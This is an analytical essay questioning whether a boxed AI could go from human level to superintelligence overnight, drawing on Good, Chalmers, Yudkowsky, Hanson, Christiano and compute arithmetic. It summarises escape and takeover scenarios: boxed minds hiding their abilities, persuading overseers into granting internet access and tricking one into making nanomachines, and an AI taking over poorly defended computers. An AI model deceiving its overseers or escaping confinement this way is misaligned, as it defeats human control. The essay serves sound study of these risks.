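# Intelligence explosion: how fast a self-improving AI could outpace human comprehension

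## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does the boxing scenario assume about its speed?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. In a process called recursive self-improvement, an AI helps build a better AI, which helps build the next. The term covers partial as well as full automation, so a laboratory whose programmers use an AI to write code for its successor already has a weak form of it. If the process goes far enough, it produces a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. Writers call it fast or slow according to how much calendar time it takes.

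Discussions of the idea often use a thought experiment called the boxing scenario. Researchers build a powerful AI and keep it isolated on a computer that can communicate only with a few overseers, through a narrow channel that is typically a text terminal. When the overseers leave one evening, the system is about as capable as they are. Overnight it repeatedly improves its own design, with each improvement helping it make the next, and by the time they next look it is far more capable than they are. The scenario depends on the strong assumption that an isolated machine can go from human level to superintelligence in hours or days. Most debate about the scenario concerns what happens afterward, and less of it examines this assumption.

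### Good's argument and its missing timetable

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion is older than the box, and it comes from the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The reasoning that follows takes him a couple of sentences. With its unstated steps written in, it runs like this:

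1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. Each new machine has the same advantage over its own designer, and puts that advantage to use.
5. Hence there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

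The philosopher David Chalmers supplied most of the argument's intermediate steps. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) pointed out that the argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. It also requires an absence of "defeaters", which are anything that stops a system from using its design ability, such as a war, an energy shortage or a lack of motivation to build a successor.

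None of the five lines mentions time. Good thought the first machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but he gave no timetable for what came after. His closest remark on pace suggests gradual rather than overnight change, and it involves hardware from outside. Discussing a story in which a machine refuses to design its own replacement, he answered that the machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He expected computer components to switch perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, yet he inferred from this that the machine would need an enormous number of parts working in parallel. He also guessed that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human ability could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, but he did not say how long that would take.

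So the claim about speed requires a separate premise that each round of improvement takes little calendar time until superintelligence is reached. To argue that superintelligence follows "soon after" the first machine that beats the best human, Chalmers explicitly adds the premise that such machines will run on hardware much faster than ours. This premise does not follow from anything Good said about intelligence, and faster hardware shortens only the part of the work that consists of thinking.

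Later summaries added speed to Good's argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with the view that machines would improve themselves, "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind", but the word "quickly" is the paper's, not Good's. Chalmers later included speed in the definition when he answered his critics. *The Singularity: A Reply* describes an intelligence explosion as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence". The term can be defined that way, but the argument then has to show that the increase would be rapid, and Good's premises do not show this.

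### How the idea acquired its speed and its box

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum Less Wrong, traces it to a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. He held that machines above a critical level of complexity could produce other machines more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. In 1951, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", but he did not estimate how long.

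Specific timescales came later, some of them from fiction. Much of the idea's present drama comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge argues by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems slowly because it must try every solution out in the world, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speed would open a comparable gap, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". Vinge cites the novelist Greg Bear's picture of major changes within hours, and admits that he can offer only analogies for what happens a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. The analogy with evolution gives a reason to expect acceleration, but not to expect major changes within hours rather than years.

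In the same essay, Vinge discusses the box, crediting the engineer Eric Drexler with the proposal that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and then examine and use their results safely. To illustrate confinement, he asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner thinks faster than the masters but never gets any cleverer. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, and he doubts that speed alone can produce it, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. The modern boxing scenario combines the two by assuming that the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its captors and uses the extra time to become a different kind of mind.

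Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who was also among the writers of the paper that added "quickly" to Good, offered an actual schedule in a 1996 essay, *Staring at the Singularity*, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by human-equivalent designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. In calendar time the total is

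2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point speed becomes infinite, or would if physics allowed it. The work per doubling never changes in subjective time, the amount of thinking a system gets done, expressed as the time a human would need for it. (The phrase implies nothing about experience.)

On this schedule, the first ten doublings take nearly all of the four years and make the designers about a thousand times faster than people. The next ten, from a thousandfold to a millionfold, take about 34 hours. That 34-hour jump comes only after a long and highly visible run-up, even though the schedule very generously assumes that new, faster computers can be produced as fast as their designers can think. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorses its estimate or its argument from hardware trends.

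Yudkowsky's later work still discussed speed but did not use that schedule. In 2002 he described role-playing experiments in "AI-boxing", in which one person played the AI. A person cannot improve their own intelligence overnight, so the experiments assumed the AI's improvement had already happened and provide no evidence about how long it would take. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson, an economist, held a long online debate about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom".

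Chalmers, who brought the subject into academic philosophy, was more cautious about dates. In his formal argument, "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, and notes that some people would say days for the last step. He also gave the most careful description of the box, which he called the "leakproof singularity". Researchers would create AI inside a simulated world, where the inhabitants might go through many cycles of building better successors while the researchers watched and decided whether to proceed. A perfectly sealed world would be pointless, because the researchers couldn't observe it without letting some information out.

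In Chalmers's version of the box, an overnight jump in intelligence probably does not happen. The simulated world runs on a real computer, whose speed and capacity limit everything inside it. Chalmers concludes that even if systems in the simulation do amplify themselves, the amplification will be limited, at least while computing power is scarce. He also considers running the AI's "brain" separately from the simulated world. This saves computation, but the AI then has no ready access to its own workings and cannot easily modify them. The people outside can also turn down the clock speed. He regards these limits as a possible advantage because they allow careful study of early systems without the worry of an explosion.

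Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these questions to a much wider readership. In a review, Brundage (2015) divides the book roughly into three parts, covering the paths to superintelligence, its dangers and possible strategies. Bostrom treated takeoff speed and confinement of the system as separate subjects, and he classified takeoffs by how long they last.

### Four claims inside one assumption

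The overnight jump sounds like a single event. It takes four separate claims to produce it:

- The loop sustains itself: each improvement makes the next one possible, for many rounds.
- The loop is fast in calendar time, so that many rounds fit between two visits by the overseers.
- The loop runs inside one system, without new chips, data or help from outside.
- The product exceeds human comprehension, and is more than a quicker or more productive version of something people can follow.

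Any of these can be true while the others are false. A loop can be fast but soon fade, as in Chalmers's example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains never add up to more than about 21%, even if they all arrive within hours. If ability instead doubles with each generation and each generation takes a year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade. That would be among the most important events in history, but it would be too slow for an overseer to miss it by being away overnight.

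The assumption most specific to the boxing scenario is that the whole explosion happens inside one system. An intelligence explosion could instead run through a whole industry, with many laboratories, chip factories and streams of new data contributing, without making any one isolated machine more capable. Good's machine acquires new equipment, which the boxed machine by definition cannot do. Because isolation cuts off supplies that the self-improvement loop might need, a tighter box makes rapid growth inside it harder to believe. A defender of the scenario has to hold that the box already contains everything necessary except better ideas.

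Whether people can understand a system is a separate question from how fast it improves. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" and notes that either could occur without the other. A system could think a million times faster than its overseers but in familiar ways, so that they could follow any one page of its work but never catch up with all of it. He also shows that the ability driving the self-improvement loop need not be the one people care about. Programming skill might amplify itself repeatedly, while skill at science or at dealing with people rises only so far as it correlates with programming skill, and he leaves open how strong that correlation would be. A single round of training by people, with no loop, might also produce a system that nobody understands.

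The boxing scenario requires all four claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Evidence about one claim may not apply to the others. For example, a measured acceleration of AI research across the industry is evidence about whether the loop is fast, but it is very little evidence about a lone computer in a locked room.

### How developers build and run a model today

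Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network and learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Today's leading AI systems roughly fit this description, but one feature of how they work makes self-improvement less simple than the scenario suggests.

A neural network is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first and usually largest stage, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, and at each point it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. An algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step over trillions of tokens, commonly for weeks or months. In later training, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems,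 a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

After training, the developers fix the weights and start running the model. This means loading the weights onto chips and computing one token after another, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. A running copy can use tools, keep notes and work on a problem for hours, but its weights ordinarily stay fixed, so it doesn't change its own network by thinking about its design.

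An AI model can contribute to self-improvement in two main ways. It can improve the software around it, such as its instructions, its tools or the way several copies divide up a job. These changes can take effect within minutes, but the underlying network stays the same. The model can also help make a successor through AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Someone has to come up with ideas for what to change, such as the network's structure, the training data or the learning algorithm, and turn them into working code. The next step is to run experiments, mostly by training smaller models to see whether an idea helps, since many ideas fail and some work only at small scale. The final step is to do the full training run and test the result. The generation time is the calendar time it takes to complete this cycle once.

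An AI confined to a box would have difficulty retraining itself quickly, because a computer big enough to run a model is usually far too small to train one. For example, if a full training run took 10,000 chips three months, a sealed server with eight of the same chips would need more than 300 years. To finish in one twelve-hour night, the AI would need a box the size of a data centre, a training method that uses less than 1/200,000 of the computation, or a way to improve the network without retraining it. Nobody can rule out discovering such methods, but anyone who proposes a scenario that relies on them should state that assumption.

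Having ideas and writing code consist almost entirely of thinking, so a machine that thinks faster than people does them faster, but experiments and training runs are limited by the speed of the chips, however fast the researcher thinks.

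## How much can a machine think while its overseers wait?

A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person gets through 10,000 days of human thinking in one calendar day, which is about 27 years. At a speed-up of a million, the same day holds about 2,700 years. Converting calendar time, which the overseers' clocks measure, into subjective time takes a single multiplication:

subjective time = calendar time × speed-up

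| Speed-up | One minute | A twelve-hour night | One day | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | half an hour | 15 days | 30 days | 7.5 years |
| 10,000 | 1 week | 14 years | 27 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 1,370 years | 2,740 years | 250,000 years |

If anything, the table understates the effect, because a machine doesn't sleep or take weekends off, while a person works perhaps 2,000 hours a year. A machine running at 10,000 times human speed would do about 120 working years of thinking in one day.

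*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a well-known description from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Physical events don't speed up, so the outside world seems almost frozen to it. In Bostrom's example, a friend drops a teacup and the emulation, running at 10,000 times human speed, watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a new one, read some scientific papers and sleep. A cup falls one metre in a little under half a second, so the fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter.

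### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom calls this a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only faster. His second form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group or individual. Following Bostrom, Pablo and Leo define the third form in *Quality superintelligence* as a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better ones.

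According to the guide's summary, Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each does well, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could ultimately lead to the others. A fast mind, for example, could spend its time working out how to build a better one. The boxing scenario works only if speed can be converted into quality overnight, but "ultimately" could mean any length of time.

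The very large speed-ups in these discussions come from comparisons of hardware. According to the guide, Bostrom says that electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. But a large language model performs many billions of operations to produce one token, so it thinks far more slowly than its transistors switch.

### Sixty billion to one

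Yudkowsky used a much larger ratio in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which puts humanity in the position of the boxed machine. Stars begin to change brightness, one per second, and each change carries one bit. Over a month and a half they deliver 4,194,304 bits, which scientists eventually interpret as a picture. The next picture starts ten years later. From successive frames, people work out much of the physics of another universe and conclude that they live in a simulation run by slow, rather dim beings. They hide their abilities, talk the beings into giving them internet access, and trick one of them into mixing vials that arrive by post, which produces nanomachines. All this takes half a billion years for humanity but only three days for the beings.

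Half a billion years is about 61 billion times as long as three days. At that ratio, the ten years between pictures last about five milliseconds for the aliens, roughly the gap between frames for a camera filming at 190 frames a second, so the story's numbers are consistent.

Yudkowsky rules out self-improvement in the story by having the hardware melt whenever anyone tries to build a powerful AI. For most of the half-billion years, nine geniuses, cloned from people known to work well together, run the Earth while nearly everyone else lies frozen. The humans in this world have an average IQ of 140 and are cleverer than the aliens as well as faster. The story therefore shows how much a fast civilisation could do with its time, but not how quickly a mind could improve itself.

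Even with this advantage, the escape takes three days. Learning the aliens' psychology and getting internet access takes thirty minutes of alien time, and discovering their network protocols takes five. Humanity needs about a century to solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, which is a twentieth of a second for the aliens. Yudkowsky doesn't break down the other seventy-one hours, but they include a postal delivery and laboratory work at alien speed.

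Yudkowsky mainly argued that people use evidence very inefficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit is loose, since twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million.

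In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out that an agent sped up while its surroundings stay the same gets less information relative to its thinking time. It can reflect longer on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but there might be a limit to what it can do with so little input. He admits that this limit is much less clear than the limit on how much data a slow agent can use.

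Yudkowsky's side of this argument is stronger when the task is to find a simple law behind data the thinker already has. But AI researchers often need the result of a training run that takes weeks. A machine can't complete that run by thinking longer about old data, though it may find a way to predict the result with less computation.

### Many copies and one fast thinker

Today's language models think far more slowly than Bostrom's emulation. A large commercial model might plausibly write 100 tokens a second, which is 4,500 words a minute at three-quarters of a word per token. That is 30 times faster than people speak (about 150 words a minute), 19 times faster than they read (about 240) and 110 times faster than they type (about 40). These are poor measures of thinking speed, because people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may need a page of text to work out something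 an expert sees immediately. Still, a speed-up of around 30 is a reasonable working figure, and even hardware that generated text ten times faster would raise it only to 300.

A laboratory can make up for this by running many copies of a model at once. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model does, because the chips must also work out how to adjust every weight. So a cluster that spent three months training a model on 10 trillion tokens could, in principle, use the next three months to generate 30 trillion tokens with it. That is nearly four million tokens a second, enough for about 39,000 copies each writing 100 tokens a second. The practical number would be lower, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

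If each copy works at 30 times human speed, 39,000 copies do about 3,200 years of human thinking in one calendar day, more than a single mind would do at a million times human speed. But no copy can finish a continuous line of thought in that day that would take a human more than 30 days.

How much this matters depends on the work. Thousands of copies can check a large body of code by taking a file each, but they help much less with a proof in which every step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel are only a little quicker than one. Splitting up work also adds communication overhead. A group may bring a variety of knowledge and approaches that one mind lacks, but according to the guide, a single fast system could have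 those too.

Hutter adds that putting more minds into a simulated society doesn't make any of them faster. The society may well invent more per year, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff was more hopeful about size, arguing in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that making one machine *n* times larger should raise its scientific output by much more than a factor of *n*, because its parts could share everything, while human colleagues must compress their ideas into words. Copies of a language model that send each other text are more like human colleagues than like the parts of Solomonoff's machine.

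An AI confined to a sealed server can do much less thinking. If the cluster has 10,000 chips and the sealed server has eight, the server can run about 31 copies. Together they do about 15 months of thinking in a twelve-hour night. That is enough for a serious research project, but it leaves no chips for experiments.

### The doubling series and the infinity point

Large amounts of thinking become a speed explosion only if the thinking leads to still faster thinking. Yudkowsky assumed that it does in his 1996 schedule, which has endless doublings in four years. The main assumption enters in lines of the original passage that Hutter quotes and Chalmers leaves out. Yudkowsky first says that computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and finally every two *subjective* years of work. The first version describes what the chip industry had been doing, while the last is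 a theory that explains it by assuming that only the designers' thinking sets the pace.

The schedule takes several things for granted:

- Thinking fills the whole two years, with no waiting for factories, deliveries or tests.
- Each doubling needs the same amount of thought as the last, however advanced the chips have become.
- Machine designers match the whole human design effort from the start, and move onto each new generation of chips at once.
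- Physics allows the doublings to continue. Chalmers concedes that it would stop them eventually, but thinks that human thought is probably nowhere near the limit.

Dropping the first assumption alone removes the infinity. If each doubling includes three months of factory work that never gets faster, no doubling can take less than three months, so infinitely many doublings would take an infinite amount of time.

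In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky himself later asked how much computing speed matters to chip designers by imagining Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. He did not claim to know how much this would delay the next generation of chips, but he thought it would be a serious mistake to expect progress to fall back to its 1998 rate. The engineers do the thinking and use computers as tools, so slower computers delay only some of the work. The 1996 schedule has the engineers themselves running on the chips, which makes computing speed matter much more but does not speed up the factory.

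The series also covers only speed. To add intelligence, Chalmers supposes that each new machine is twice as fast as its predecessor and 10% more intelligent. After twenty generations, the machines are about a million times as fast but only 6.7 times as intelligent. Nobody has defined a scale for intelligence, so it is unclear what 6.7 times means.

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay, Solomonoff had reached an infinity by another route. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Two equations connect them:

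dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation describes buying machine researchers. *R* is the rate of spending, and *R* = 1 means that a year's budget, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The second makes the rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* to 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double *x* every four years, as he thought it was then doing. Combining the equations gives

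dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He put it at 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (Exact integration gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.)

Solomonoff's main example has *R* = 0.1, with ten million dollars a year to spend on machines when a community's worth of machines costs a hundred million. The community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold and reaches a hundredfold about six weeks before the infinity point. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He warned that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and claimed only that a growth factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely.

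Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, and mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Solomonoff's equations fit the second description better, because they contain no term for how fast any machine thinks. The total capacity that money can buy grows without limit. All of it comes from suppliers, so the result doesn't apply to a machine in a sealed box. Solomonoff's model also shares Yudkowsky's central assumption, since doubling research capacity always halves the time to the next improvement and no part of the work continues at its old speed.

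### What waiting does to a fast thinker

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work inspired, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. Suppose that a research project takes one unit of time, that thinking takes up a share *p* of it, and that waiting for machines takes up the rest, 1 − *p*. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it now takes *p/s*, and the waiting takes as long as before. The project as a whole speeds up by

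S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, *p/s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If researchers spend half their time waiting, thinking 10,000 times faster makes research 1.9998 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking makes it exactly twice as fast. If they spend a tenth of their time waiting, research can become at most ten times faster. For research to go 10,000 times faster overall, they would have to spend less than 53 minutes of each year waiting, even if their thinking took no time.

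The formula assumes that the project keeps the same proportion of thinking to waiting. A very fast researcher would surely change it. It could catch mistakes before starting an expensive run, choose fewer and more informative experiments, and work on other projects while it waits. This can raise the ceiling by an amount that depends on how well extra thought can substitute for computing power.

The effect of faster thinking also depends on what made it faster. Hutter observes that if an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, only the speed of their interaction changes. Faster chips have this effect on AI research because they speed up both the researcher and its experiments, so the researcher spends the same share of its time waiting on computation. A boxed machine can't obtain faster chips, but it could discover a method for thinking faster on the chips it has. Unless that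 method also reduces the computation needed for training, the machine's experiments take as long as before and it spends a larger share of its time waiting.

A training run that takes three calendar months lasts 2,500 subjective years for a machine thinking at 10,000 times human speed. After planning for that long, the machine might well design a far better second run than people could, but it would still have the results of only one run to work from.

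A fast enough machine could do an enormous amount of thinking between two visits from its overseers, as the overnight premise assumes. The arithmetic doesn't show that the machine would also become much more capable in that time, unless thinking alone can make it so. At a million times human speed, a machine left alone for twelve hours could do 1,370 years' worth of human thinking, but a three-month training run started when the overseer left would be only about half of one per cent complete.

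## Why did some thinkers expect hours and others years?

Estimates of how long a takeoff would last run from minutes to centuries. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted them into three classes, which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sets out as follows:

- A fast takeoff takes minutes to days.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years.
- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

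The classes reflect how much people could do during a takeoff. In a fast one, they would have no time to deliberate and might not notice anything until it was over. A moderate one, lasting months or years, would allow some response, though probably not new institutions. A slow one, lasting decades, would leave time to train experts, test precautions and pass laws. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

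Some of the disagreement about how long a takeoff would last is about when it begins and ends. AI Impacts notes that writers are generally vague about what would count as a takeoff. Two people who expect exactly the same events may give different estimates, with one saying "years" because they count from when AI first helps with research, and the other saying "weeks" because they count from when a machine overtakes the best human researchers.

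### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to quickly pull far ahead of everyone else, mainly because of feedback. Natural selection designed the human brain, and human brains produced science, but science has not yet redesigned the brain. Whoever first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, still had to think with an ordinary brain afterwards. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be the first designer whose work improves its own ability to design.

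He illustrated the difference with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y = m·t*. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, growth depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m·y, so y = e^(m·t)

Self-improvement would be more complicated than this, with several such processes feeding one another. Yudkowsky thought that if they were joined into a loop, usually either each improvement would lead to too little further improvement and the process would stop, or improvement would keep accelerating. For example, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimises itself gets faster only once, by perhaps 50%. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He thought a self-improving AI would progress at a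 pace people find comfortable only if diminishing returns were almost exactly right.

Yudkowsky's second argument came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet humans build things that no chimpanzee could. Natural selection got from ape intelligence to human intelligence without any insight, and without each step becoming much harder than the last. Yudkowsky inferred that general intelligence depends mostly on "architecture", a modest number of deep design principles, and that a small team might discover the missing ones.

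The third argument was that an AI's improvements would stay within that AI and compound. AI projects in 2008 wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other. Yudkowsky compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other. An AI could modify its own code much more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI with a different design. In a 2011 debate, he said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a programming team combines a few new insights with published ones, works in private for a while, and ends up with an AI that can reprogram itself.

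### How fast was "foom" supposed to be?

The feedback argument does not determine how fast capability grows. In the bond equation, *m* is the growth rate, and the doubling time is about 0.69/*m*. Growth is exponential whether *m* is 0.05 per year, which doubles capability every 14 years, or 0.05 per hour, which doubles it every 14 hours. Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the argument is his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*. A reader of the post made this objection and asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate *m*.

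Yudkowsky wrote in the post that nobody could predict the trajectory quantitatively, because real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls. Another reader replied that, if so, he could not rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a keyhole is without knowing the exact path of the asteroid that might pass through it. He argued that most possible speeds are either far too slow for people to notice or far too fast for them to follow, so a speed in between would be a coincidence. The reader responded that people do all the early work of improving an AI and build its parts, so the process starts out tied to human timescales. This seems to me the better argument, and it means that a speed in the human range would not be a coincidence, at least until the AI no longer needs people.

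*Hard Takeoff* also describes a jump that needs no new ideas. An AI running on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many legally. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself. The planned changes still take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on the extra hardware too. He compares this to piling up uranium, where adding more of the same material can turn a fading reaction into a growing one.

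A boxed AI can't do this because it can't reach the other computers, but its own hardware could have unused capacity. Yudkowsky suspected that programmers were using their machines very badly, and that the right algorithm might suddenly run high-quality thought at computer speed on hardware they already owned. Of his mechanisms, this one fits the boxing scenario best, though it depends on an algorithm that nobody had found.

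Hanson summarized the claim as one AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world within roughly a week. He estimated that this would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, with one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right except for the very end. He expected that the AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before mastering molecular nanotechnology, and keep growing after that. He thought a week was possible, since a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations in that time, but he said his argument would work just as well if the takeoff lasted two years.

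Even Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, did not rest his argument on it happening overnight. The shorter figures often came from critics. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson described the claim as being that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could grow powerful enough to take over the world in, for example, a weekend. The difference matters because people might notice a two-year process after one year. Hanson said the world would then have a year to stop it, and Yudkowsky answered that past projects had stayed secret for two years.

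### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve each other, keep them secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, better than almost anyone, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team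 broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up in a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was weak because a mouse helps an engineer with a small part of the job and doesn't change the engineer's brain. This is a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't address Hanson's wider point about detail. Yudkowsky had argued that the visible flaws in human thinking leave plenty of room for improvement above the human level. Hanson answered that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

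Hanson also had a different account of history, in which the human economy's growth rate had jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each jump made growth perhaps a hundred or more times faster. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage because their neighbours could copy them and because they needed each other's products. Edinburgh, for example, was one of the first places to industrialise but did not take over the world. Hanson compared the lone AI project to Captain Nemo, who invents a submarine, undersea cities and more with a few companions on an island. He still saw a small chance that Yudkowsky was right and was glad that somebody was working on it.

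Hanson also expected fast change. Yudkowsky took him to expect a world economy that doubles every month, which would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. They disagreed mainly about whether such growth would happen in one place or across the whole economy.

### Christiano's doublings

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

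In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output doubles in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year. At today's rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's takeoff would therefore be far faster than anything in economic history, and Bostrom would class it as moderate. AI would also change the world sooner, because weaker systems would already have large effects before the strongest arrive.

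Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is nearly always easier to make. It may cost more, work less reliably or do fewer jobs, but if many people are competing and it is nearly as useful, somebody will make it first. Before there is AI that can double the economy in a year, there should be AI that can grow it by, say, 50% in a year, and he thinks the gap between the two is probably years. By the time a system can improve AI on its own, slightly weaker systems will already have been speeding up the research, so the new one will add less than it would have without them.

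Yudkowsky's evolutionary example suggests that general intelligence may have a threshold, below which weaker versions can exist but are of little use. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but almost no technology. Similarly, a lump of uranium at 99% of its critical mass does not produce 99% of a nuclear explosion. Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach such a threshold when it understood AI theory well enough to redesign itself.

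Christiano responds that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, and that the ability to accumulate technology became important only late. AI developers select for useful work at every stage, so they have good reason to find and sell intermediate versions. I think this weakens the chimpanzee analogy considerably but doesn't rule out a threshold. Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

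A surplus of hardware could also cause a jump. If the world had far more computing power than AI developers were using, a program that made good use of it could spread across all of it at once. The jump would be smaller if AI already used most of the available hardware. A developer that is spending as much as it can on chips and still running short has little surplus to draw on.

The definition uses growth in world output, which is a weak measure of how fast one machine in a laboratory is improving. A system could become superintelligent in a month and have no effect on output if nobody let it do anything, or if building factories and changing laws took years.

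### Chollet's argument from culture and science

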